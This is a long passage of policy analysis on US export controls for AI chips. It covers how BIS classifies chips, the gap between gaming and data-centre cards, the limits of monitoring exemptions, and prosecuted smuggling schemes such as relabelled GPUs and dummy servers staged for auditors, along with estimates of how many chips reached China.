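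Such an order would be hard to hide from the manufacturer. Reuters reported in January 2024 that Oxford Nanopore expected annual revenue of £169 million, or about $215 million, from its research tools business. Even at $38,000 each, 800 machines would equal a seventh of that revenue. The sequencer's software also sends performance data to the company, which might notice that hundreds of new machines had never read any DNA. But Oxford Nanopore collects this data for technical support and has no remote access to the machines, so it isn't a reliable safeguard.

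The computing unit is convenient to repurpose because it is a separate 26-kilogram box that runs Linux, with 512 gigabytes of main memory and, in the earlier specification, NVLink connections between its four GPUs. It is less suited to large runs because it has only two network ports of 10 gigabits per second each. The Tsinghua team that trained Puro-2B on gaming cards had a 400-gigabit connection for every eight cards. A cluster of unmodified sequencer units would probably spend much of its time waiting for data.

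The basic IGX Thor module has a different weakness, slow memory. It can read 273 gigabytes per second, less than a sixth of the RTX 5090's rate, although its nominal arithmetic speed is slightly higher. The complete system is better equipped, but much of its speed comes from a workstation graphics card that Nvidia also sells separately, so buying the card by itself would be simpler.

A laboratory could more plausibly use its own sequencer for a small training run between experiments. Four A100s at 40 per cent utilisation could repeat the Puro-2B run in about thirteen months. No proposed limit on training is meant to catch repurposing on that scale. Ordinary smuggling has been far more productive for anyone who wants thousands of chips.

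### How export rules treat a chip inside a machine

US export rules can treat a medical machine more leniently than the chips inside it. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 774*, equipment specially designed for medical treatment or the practice of medicine falls into EAR99, the residual category of the export rules, even if it contains components that BIS controls individually. Most goods in EAR99 need no licence. This rule does not apply to machines with components that BIS controls because of nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons.

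BIS controls AI chips mainly on other grounds, so a CT scanner containing a restricted accelerator would seem to qualify as EAR99. This is an inference, because the provision doesn't mention AI chips and BIS last amended it in 2017, five years before the first AI chip controls. The provision was still in force in July 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 774*.

The provision is difficult to exploit because a component counts as part of the machine only if the machine needs it to work, the manufacturer normally includes it in the sale, and the two leave the country together. A box of spare GPUs sent to a hospital would not qualify. BIS also applies the same technical specifications to new and used goods, so a GPU removed from an old scanner and exported by itself would fall under the rules for GPUs.

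A licence exception in US federal regulations (eCFR) allows exports of EAR99 medical devices even to Russia and Belarus. It also covers parts, but only if they are themselves EAR99 and exclusively for use in or with such devices, and a data-centre GPU meets neither condition.

The provision doesn't cover medical research, so it excludes Oxford Nanopore's PromethION, a sequencer sold for research use only. In its January 2024 revenue warning, the company said that US rules on AI chips had slowed its growth in China and the Middle East. It also blamed delayed orders from large customers, and the figures that Reuters reported did not separate the two effects. A year later, UKTN's *Oxford Nanopore warns of ‘risks to US federal funding’ as shares slip* (2025) reported that the company was still warning investors about tighter export controls. The controls seem to affect scientific instruments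 that contain accelerators.

Tracking rules for medical devices would not help a verifier find the chips. In the United States and the European Union, most medical devices carry a unique device identification code. One part of the code identifies the manufacturer and model, and another gives production details such as a serial or batch number. The code applies to the whole machine and does not identify the GPU inside. If a hospital replaced the accelerator with a weaker card, the machine's code would still be correct. The US Food and Drug Administration's public database lists only models, not individual machines. To make the accelerator traceable, the manufacturer would have to record the chip's identifier alongside the machine's serial number.

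### Buying ordinary GPUs for a declared purpose

A buyer with a plausible medical or scientific purpose can switch an ordinary server from the declared work to AI training without taking anything apart. The buyer only has to load different software, as with the weather institute's GPUs in the earlier example.

The size of an order gives the seller some evidence. The machines above use between one and four accelerators each, so a hospital that orders 1,000 data-centre GPUs to process its scans is probably asking for far more than it needs. A research institute could justify the same order much more easily, since it might openly plan to train neural networks. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports that GE HealthCare uses Nvidia GPUs to develop the neural networks that reconstruct images in its MRI scanners. Medical use can therefore include AI training, and a rule that tried to separate the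 two would catch honest buyers.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that sellers compare a customer's declared use with its line of business. The customer would state what it does and what it plans to run, and an accredited auditor would check this against company registers, annual reports and financial statements. Unusually heavy computing at a biology laboratory, for example, would prompt further questions. They rate the method's effectiveness as low because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business justifies the order. They recommend it mainly for countries without a high risk of diversion, or in combination with other checks.

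A drug company has already traded in restricted chips, though as an exporter. Using trade data, Lin, Srivastava and colleagues found in *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (2024) that India's Shreya Life Sciences sent 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August 2024. Specifications for 998 of them showed H100s inside. This server model holds eight GPUs, so those 998 would contain about 8,000 H100s, more than the 6,500 needed for a ninety-day training run of GPT-4's size. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indian pharm co. exports Dell Technologies' servers to Russia despite intl. restrictions* (2024) lists the company as not having responded.

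The case is only partly comparable, because the chips were in standard servers and the trade data do not show that Shreya declared a medical purpose or that anyone in Russia trained a model. It still shows the limits of checking a company's line of business. Exporting a thousand AI servers looks odd for a drugmaker, but a drugmaker that buys them could say it wants to search for new drugs.

### Exempting scientific work from monitoring

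Honest scientific users create a problem for any system that monitors training. Shavit's proposed logging relies on model weights, which a climate simulation does not have. Because such work is hard to tell from training, Shavit concludes that some chips would have to be exempt. Education and small research projects might also need exemptions because compliance would cost them too much. The verifier could then vouch only for chips whose owners had agreed to monitoring, and would have to press owners to include more over time.

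Even a small exemption can hide a large training run. A company with 100,000 H100s that may exempt 5 per cent of them for simulations has 5,000 unmonitored chips, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 3,250 for ninety days. Inspecting the other 95,000 would not reveal the run. A percentage limit is therefore much riskier for a large owner than for a small one, and an absolute limit on the number of exempt chips would be safer. Several owners could still pool their exempt chips, so the verifier would also need to track the total across owners.

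For classrooms and small laboratories, Shavit suggests restricting the links between exempt chips so that they can't work together on a large training run. This would suit climate centres less well because large simulations also need chips to exchange data quickly. Inspectors would need a way to confirm afterwards how the owner had connected the chips, a problem Shavit leaves unsolved.

Shavit also sketches two ways to avoid exemptions. The tools that translate scientific programs into instructions for the chip could attach a digital signature showing that a program was not for training. Alternatively, every chip could occasionally save a copy of its memory and code, and inspectors could later work out which copies came from large training runs. The second approach needs a reliable test for training code, which is still missing. Use of an already trained model is easier to check, because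 the model's weights are in memory and an inspector could check them much as they would check weights from training.

The checks that Avellar and Grunewald considered practical in 2026 do not supply such a test. They looked only at methods that a government could introduce within about a year, so more experimental work may be closer to providing one. Besides the line-of-business check, they propose that cloud companies add up the computing each customer uses, which they rate as moderately effective. This could reveal that a supposed imaging project had used 10²⁵ FLOP, provided that the companies shared their figures so that a customer could not avoid detection by splitting the work among them. It would not reveal what the customer had computed or cover a laboratory that owned its servers.

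## How do export rules tell a gaming chip from an AI chip?

US export rules classify a chip by how fast it can calculate and whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. Companies can export the fastest gaming cards to China under lighter conditions than data-centre GPUs, and slightly slower cards need neither a licence nor advance notice. Nvidia has designed several cards to be just slow enough for that second group.

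### How BIS scores a chip

BIS lists AI chips under control number 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. The text of 3A090 in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) relies on two quantities. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the largest number of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, that the chip can theoretically perform. Twice this number is usually the speed on the data sheet. TPP is that doubled number multiplied by the bit length, which is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. For example, 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip handles several formats, its highest score counts. Speeds that assume software can skip some of the arithmetic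 do not count.

The second quantity is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The stricter category, 3A090.a, contains chips that meet either of these conditions:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92

A lower category, 3A090.b, covers chips with a density below 5.92 that have either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Without the density test, a maker could split one fast processor into several small ones that each scored less than 4,800, and a customer could buy more of them.

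The H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second, so its TPP is 15,832. Its silicon covers 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 19.4. The TPP agrees with a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which works out to about 16,000 for an H100 or H200.

The RTX 5090 has a TPP of 6,704 and a density of about 8.9, based on a 16-bit speed of 419 trillion FLOP per second. Nvidia caps that speed at 209.5 trillion when the card keeps a 32-bit running total, which slows training. The capped speed would give a TPP of only 3,352, but BIS considers only the size of the numbers the card multiplies and uses the highest speed available.

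### "Designed or marketed" for data centres

On these numbers, both chips belong in 3A090.a, but a note to the rule separates them by purpose. A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres is outside 3A090 if its TPP is below 4,800. If its TPP is 4,800 or higher, it stays in the category, but the exporter may be able to use a licence exception.

The table applies this to five Nvidia products. The scores are calculated from published speeds and are not BIS rulings.

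| Chip | TPP | Density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 (data centre) | 15,832 | 19.4 | Needs a licence |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | 6,704 | 8.9 | May qualify for an exception |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,280 | 8.7 | May qualify for an exception |
| RTX 5090D (gaming, for China) | 4,750 | 6.3 | Outside 3A090 |
| RTX 4090D (gaming, for China) | 4,700 | 7.7 | Outside 3A090 |

The last two cards score less than 4,800, but their densities are above 5.92, which would put them in the stricter category if Nvidia sold them for servers instead of gaming.

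### The exception for the fastest gaming cards

In *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, BIS sets out two related exceptions for exporters. NAC covers exports to China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies whose headquarters or parent company is there. ACA covers other restricted destinations. Both exceptions cover the weaker data-centre chips in 3A090.b, but not data-centre chips in 3A090.a.

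To use NAC, an exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping. The notice includes the chip's TPP and performance density, along with a data sheet or similar document showing how the maker designed and marketed the chip. By the end of the 25 days, BIS either confirms that the exporter can use the exception or requires a licence application. One notice can cover repeated shipments of the same product to the same end user, up to the quantity and value listed in the notice.

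ACA requires a purchase order but no notice to BIS. It also covers transfers within China, so a Chinese company that receives RTX 5090s under NAC may be able to resell them to another Chinese company without telling BIS. BIS would know the first buyer but might not know who has the cards a year later. Neither exception applies if another rule requires a licence because of the buyer or the intended use.

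### How Nvidia designed cards for China

The first chip controls, in October 2022, combined a limit on speed with a limit on links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had slower links. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023) records that BIS replaced the original test in 3A090 with the current categories a year later. The new test no longer depended on links, and it covered the RTX 4090.

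Nvidia then released the RTX 4090D for China, with about 11 per cent fewer processing cores. Reducing the 4090's score by the same proportion gives about 4,700. For the next generation, Nvidia kept all the cores but cut the speed of AI arithmetic. It advertised 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the RTX 5090 and 2,375 trillion for the 5090D, both assuming that software skips half the arithmetic. Without that assumption, the 5090D scores 4,750, 1 per cent below the threshold.

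A later model, the RTX 5090D V2, has less memory and lower memory bandwidth than the ordinary 5090, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. Memory size and bandwidth don't affect TPP, so the published score alone doesn't explain the change. Nvidia intended the card for gamers and 3D artists, but AI developers in China used it too.

Nvidia also designed a data-centre chip, the H20, for the Chinese market. Its speed of 148 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which 3A090.b can begin. Building below a threshold is legal, and Nvidia reduced the performance of each of these chips to do so. But the 5090D still has 71 per cent of the 5090's score, and exporters do not have to notify BIS about it.

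### The position at the end of 2026

In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export the H200 to China and began deciding case by case, under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips qualify for this review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Shipments of each product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to US customers. An independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, and the exporter must list the buyer's remote users in China and certain other countries.

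The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This prevents a maker from designing a new chip to score 20,999 and claiming the same treatment.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the policy would allow Chinese buyers just under a million H200s. A million H200s can do about as much 16-bit training arithmetic as 4.7 million RTX 5090s. If China received anywhere near that many H200s, tighter rules on gaming cards would make little difference to its total computing power.

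China has also restricted purchases. Tang and Tran describe reports that Beijing was approving imports selectively, sometimes on condition that buyers also bought Chinese chips under a "70:30" ratio. Tom's Hardware reported that the government was still refusing to let Chinese AI companies buy H200s as of May 2026. The same article cites a Financial Times report, based on a document and two unnamed people, that Chinese customs had added the 5090D V2 to a list of banned goods on 15 May.

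The card maker Colorful denied that China had banned the RTX 5090 D v2, according to *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026). Colorful had a commercial reason to deny a ban because it was launching a new version of the card, but the launch is also some evidence that sales were continuing. In November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) described both legal routes to Nvidia's computing power, renting abroad and buying compliant cards, as shrinking.

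The US rule of November 2026 mainly changed where and for whom exporters need licences. The 2025 text required a licence for 3A090.a chips worldwide, but BIS had said it would not enforce the wider scheme. In practice, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), the requirement covered about 40 countries, plus companies anywhere with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Besides the five countries named earlier, Holland & Knight list a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no change to the TPP formula.

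The gaming-card exceptions seem to have survived. CustomsMobile still listed NAC and ACA in March 2026, and Holland & Knight does not name them among the exceptions the November rule removed.

The new rule on data centres may still cover gaming cards. It requires a licence above 12 million TPP for data centres that serve companies from China and other embargoed countries, when the exporter knows about that use. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s or 1,790 RTX 5090s. Over ninety days at 40 per cent utilisation, that many H200s could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a ninth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

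The RTX 5090 is in 3A090, so it would count towards this limit, and the exceptions don't apply where such a rule requires a licence. An exporter who knew about the data centre therefore could not rely on the card being a gaming product. The 5090D is outside 3A090 and would not count.

### Why both kinds of test have weaknesses

A test based on marketing reflects the maker's intent, but the risk depends on how the buyer uses the chip. The RTX 4090 and Nvidia's L40S server card contain the same graphics chip design, but only the 4090 can qualify for license exception NAC. When workshops rebuild gaming cards for servers, they change how the cards can be used but not how Nvidia designed or marketed them.

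A chip doesn't count as a gaming product if it is either designed or marketed for data centres, so a maker could not add fast server links to a card and simply call it a gaming product. For the fastest cards going to China, BIS also sees the data sheet and can refuse the export. Exporters don't have to submit anything for cards below the 4,800 performance threshold, so BIS has no chance to review those.

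A technical test would remove the argument about intentions, but it's hard to find a measurement that separates gaming chips from AI chips. Transistor count wouldn't work, since the RTX 5090, a gaming card, has about 92 billion transistors and the H100, an AI chip, has about 80 billion. Applying the existing thresholds to every chip would catch ordinary gaming cards. The RTX 5070, which launched at $549, has a TPP of almost 2,000 and a performance density of about 7.5, enough for the stricter category.

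Link speed and memory look more promising as tests because gaming cards are weakest there. But a maker can slow the links between chips and leave the processor alone, as Nvidia did with the A800. A rule based on high-bandwidth memory would miss server cards like the L40S, which use ordinary graphics memory. Combining several measurements would make each redesign more expensive, though makers would still know exactly which limits to stay below.

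BIS already treats chip factories more strictly than sellers of finished cards. A factory or packaging company that exports an advanced processor must presume that the chip is in 3A090.a and meant for data centres. It can overcome the presumption with an approved designer's data sheet, or if the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and an acceptable company packages it. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. The presumption shifts the burden of proof when the designer is little known, but BIS still relies on an established company's data sheet to decide how to treat a gaming chip.

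### Should the distinction stay?

IAPS recommended that BIS keep the distinction for now and look for a technical replacement. It argued that makers could design around any precise classification, and that nobody had yet proposed one that was good enough. It wanted BIS to use its discretion in the meantime:

- refuse exceptions to companies on US restricted lists and to others closely tied to them
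- refuse exceptions for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads
- make exporters commit to proper checks on customers as a condition of using an exception
- monitor how many gaming cards reach countries of concern and whether buyers use them for large AI workloads

The second recommendation would introduce a technical judgement for which BIS publishes no number, so a designer could not build to just below a threshold. However, a maker could also spend years developing a card without knowing whether it could sell it. The first recommendation is partly in force, because the exceptions already exclude transactions that need a licence because of who the buyer is, but close partners of listed companies are harder to cover.

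IAPS also asked Congress to confirm that BIS can and must restrict fast gaming cards if they threaten national security, and to raise the agency's budget from $191 million to the $223 million it had requested for 2025. More staff would help with monitoring, but monitoring works poorly for cards that companies can export without notifying BIS.

One argument against the distinction is that chip makers already design around it. A 4090D or 5090D would be a controlled chip if Nvidia sold it for servers, and the Tsinghua cluster showed that 96 gaming cards can train a small language model together. BIS could respond by ending NAC for cards that score 4,800 or more. Few ordinary customers in China would lose much, because Nvidia already makes slower versions for them. But the change would also achieve little, because buyers could still get a 5090D, which has most of the full version's computing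 power.

Controlling the slower versions too would require a threshold low enough to affect many ordinary gamers, or a list of individual models that BIS would have to keep updating. IAPS's recommendation is therefore still reasonable for single cards. Large groups of cards can be treated differently, because almost no gamer needs 1,790 of them. With a limit on the total in a data centre, like the one BIS introduced in November, BIS doesn't have to decide whether each card is a gaming product. The limit could cover the 5090D if BIS extended it to cards outside 3A090, but enforcing it would require finding out where the cards were.

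### The makers' own barriers

Nvidia's licence for the driver software that runs its gaming cards forbids use in data centres. The ban has kept the RTX 5090 off most public rental platforms, whose operators are visible and have a business relationship with Nvidia to protect. It hasn't stopped workshops in China from rebuilding gaming cards for server racks. IAPS suggests that makers also void the warranty and withdraw support when they suspect data-centre use. Large companies might care about this, but customers who buy a card that a workshop has already taken apart probably don't expect the warranty to apply.

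The cap on the RTX 5090's arithmetic works without anyone's cooperation. It applies to a type of operation, so the card does not have to detect which program is running. The cap limited the Tsinghua team's 16-bit arithmetic, but the card's low price more than made up for this. The cap gives customers with large models a reason to buy data-centre GPUs, while small runs remain cheap.

Nvidia has also tried to block one use of its gaming cards. In February 2021 it released the RTX 3060 with a limit that roughly halved the card's speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to leave more cards for gamers. The driver, the card's firmware and the chip enforced the limit together. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that removed it. Outside programmers recovered part of the lost speed later that year, and by May 2022 mining software could reach full speed on the affected cards.

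Limiting mining was easier than limiting training would be, because Ethereum mining was one well-defined calculation, whereas training uses the same matrix arithmetic as many scientific programs and the AI features in games. Miners had a strong financial reason to defeat the lock, and so would developers without access to data-centre GPUs. Once one group had succeeded, other owners only had to download its software. A lock built more deeply into the chip might last longer, but the experience with the mining limit gives little reason to rely on one.

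Chipmakers currently have a commercial reason to keep the two product lines somewhat separate, because weaker gaming cards protect sales of more expensive data-centre GPUs. IAPS warns that this incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only way for US companies to earn money from Chinese AI developers. Nvidia would then have a reason to make its gaming cards better at AI training, up to whatever limit BIS set.

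## How have chips been diverted so far?

In the known smuggling cases, buyers mostly got AI chips from ordinary suppliers, named a customer who did not need a US licence, and sent the chips on to China. US prosecutors have brought about six such cases, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. At least two people and one company have pleaded guilty. Most of the other claims are still allegations, made in complaints (sworn statements that open a criminal case) or indictments (formal charges by a grand jury).

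### Customers who did not pay

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang ran ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, founded shortly after the first chip controls. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* alleges that they exported GPUs worth tens of millions of dollars to China without a licence between October 2022 and July 2025. At least 21 shipments went to freight forwarders, companies that arrange transport for other people's goods, in Singapore and Malaysia.

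None of the supposed recipients had paid ALX for the goods. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Investigators also say that a December 2024 shipment carried a false description of its GPUs, and that the defendants' phones contained messages about using Malaysia to evade the controls. Agents arrested both defendants in August 2025, and neither had entered a plea when the department announced the arrests.

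Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, faces similar allegations on a larger scale. The Department of Justice announced Lui's arrest on 1 October 2026 in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The indictment has three counts: conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors say Lui and others gave US manufacturers documents naming permitted users in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight forwarders send the servers on to China.

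According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), Lui ordered 27 servers with H100s for about $7.6 million, and a packing list recorded their shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. The packing list may have been accurate about the first leg of the journey, but it could not show where the servers went next.

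Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that two shipping companies in Malaysia paid Earthmade more than $176 million in the first ten months of 2024. Shipping companies have little use for that many AI servers, so the real customers were probably elsewhere. Prosecutors asked the court to hold Lui without bail as a flight risk, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

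The Earthmade case may also involve gaming cards. Connor (2026) reports in *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named* that the alleged scheme included both cards. The Los Angeles Times names the A100 and H100 "among" the chips, so its list may be incomplete. The RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025, after the main shipments of 2023 and 2024, but prosecutors say the conspiracy continued until at least mid-August, so later shipments are possible. Without a quantity for either card, the case is weak evidence that smugglers are moving gaming cards on a large scale.

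Bank records can expose a false customer by showing who paid for the chips. They are less useful if the declared buyer has enough financial backing to pay from its own account.

### Relabelled chips in Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation that had led to a guilty plea in Texas and two arrests elsewhere. According to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the first defendant, Alan Hao Hsu, exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026, and he faced up to ten years in prison.

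Hao Global was a poor match for orders of that size. Hsu founded it in 2014, but it was inactive until October 2024, when it began buying chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that the company used a false address in a vacant office suite. Hsu acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the United States without a licence, then shipped the first batch to Singapore as "Computer Servers". The batch went from there to Hong Kong. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme.

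Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of Hsu's chips had reached China. US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei said that enforcement kept roughly another $100 million worth from leaving the country, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The $160 million in the headline is therefore the value of all the chips Hsu tried to smuggle, about three times the value of those that reached China.

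Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company, faces separate allegations that involve relabelling GPUs. According to the complaint, intermediaries and straw buyers, who buy goods on someone else's behalf, told sellers that the GPUs were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers at US warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with ones for "SANDKYAN", an invented company, and the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts.

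An undercover agent watched the relabelling at a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. Checking the export papers against the boxes might have found nothing wrong, because both carried the same false description. To detect the fraud, someone would have had to open a box and recognise the hardware.

Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company. They allege that Yuan recruited people to inspect the mislabelled GPUs for a Hong Kong logistics company and agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China. After US authorities detained some of the goods, Yuan allegedly helped prepare a false story about the customer to get them released. Gong and Yuan were in custody in December 2025, and the charges against them were unproven.

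### Dummy servers for the inspectors

The largest case involves Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw; a Taiwan sales manager, Ruei-Tsang Chang; and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. The company is not a defendant, and said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its rules and that it was cooperating with the government.

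The declared buyer was a company in Southeast Asia. The indictment alleges that the company ordered the servers for customers in China and gave the manufacturer false documents about where they would go. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, the servers allegedly passed through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, and a logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went to China.

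The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Press accounts often give the value of the diverted servers as $2.5 billion, which is about what the Southeast Asian company spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. In the Earthmade order, each server cost about $280,000, or $35,000 per chip if it held the usual eight. At that price, $510 million would buy about 14,500 H100s, more than twice the 6,500 needed for a ninety-day training run of GPT-4's size. Some of the servers held newer chips, so the actual number is uncertain.

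The manufacturer's auditors were supposed to check that the buyer still had its servers. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) describes how the defendants allegedly evaded this check. Two of the men helped to fill a rented warehouse with non-working copies of the servers. Sun photographed and filmed these dummy servers for an auditor, who was elsewhere at entertainment paid for by the buyer. Anyone relying on that audit would have believed that a person had visited the warehouse and counted the machines.

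The US government's own inspection was harder to pass because a Commerce Department officer came to look at the servers. According to the indictment, Sun helped stage dummies again in December 2025 and lied to the officer about servers that had already gone to China. Prosecutors say there were thousands of dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded people using hair dryers to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies and their boxes. Unlike in Gatekeeper, where false labels allegedly disguised real chips, the serial numbers here were genuine and allegedly made worthless machines look like the missing servers. An inspector could therefore match every number on a list and still miscount the real servers. Switching on a few machines would have been a better test than checking serial numbers.

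Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to obstruction of justice and three counts of conspiracy (to violate export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the United States). Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gives 8 September 2027 as the expected sentencing date. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. Liaw's trial was due to start on 2 November 2026, but Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that it was delayed until March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. Sun's plea supports the account of the scheme but does not establish what Liaw or Chang knew.

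Singapore is investigating possible false declarations in server purchases. Its home affairs ministry said in November 2026 that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation, a claim the company disputes.

Taiwanese prosecutors described a similar deception in August 2026, when they charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, over 74 servers that allegedly went to China. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan* that the defendants allegedly forged documents and staged a data-centre audit, and that officials seized another 56 servers at the border. Breaking US export controls is not itself a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors relied on other offences such as breach of trust.

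The Taiwanese group allegedly moved the servers with forklifts and shipping containers, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that servers of this kind were too big to smuggle. Some weigh several thousand pounds and are as large as a refrigerator. But a server's size does little to expose it when it travels as commercial cargo with false papers.

### What public records add

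Criminal cases cover only the schemes that investigators discovered and could prosecute. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, looked for other schemes in Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. It identified three probable routes to Chinese users.

The first route is direct purchase by universities and research institutes. Between July 2025 and January 2026 they bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, about $30,000 each. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. Such purchases can appear openly in government records because US law does not bind sellers inside China.

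A purchase record doesn't show when or how a chip entered China. An A100 imported before October 2022 could have arrived legally. The 56 chips are also far too few for a training run near any proposed limit. These records are better evidence that restricted chips were still available in China three years after the controls began.

C4ADS also found 50 shipments, together worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, close to the price of one server in the Earthmade order, so all 50 may have contained only about 400 GPUs. C4ADS counted only shipments whose documents named the chips, so its total would exclude any described as "generic computer parts", as in Gatekeeper. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

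The third route is harder to assess. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to Bloomberg's review of trade records. C4ADS traced a complex group of owners who may have ties to China. This ownership is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that any chip left its declared site.

NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Megaspeed rented much of its hardware to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Renting did not require moving the chips, so a physical count would find them where they belonged. But GZERO Media reports that some servers Megaspeed acquired allegedly ended up with a technology company in Shanghai.

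US authorities opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed*. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List in November 2026, so exporters need a licence to supply them and should expect a refusal. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, does not say that diversion occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department's criminal investigation had not led to charges when the company was listed.

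### How many chips have reached China?

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is very uncertain, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so a faster chip counts as more than one and a slower chip as less.

US officials have given a lower figure, but only as a minimum. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* cites a Bloomberg report that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors. Unnamed US officials now believe that at least that many have already reached China. The 115,000 figure was originally the data centres' planned capacity, which does not show that the operators obtained the chips. The officials' view may rest on intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

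The Super Micro, Earthmade, Gatekeeper and ALX prosecutions together involve about $3 billion in alleged purchases and exports. That is roughly 85,000 H100s at $35,000 each, or an eighth of Epoch's median estimate. The figure is inflated because it includes all $2.5 billion of the Southeast Asian company's purchases and the shipments that agents stopped. But it may also miss some computing power, because newer chips deliver more for the money. Even doubled, the figure would be well below the bottom of Epoch's range.

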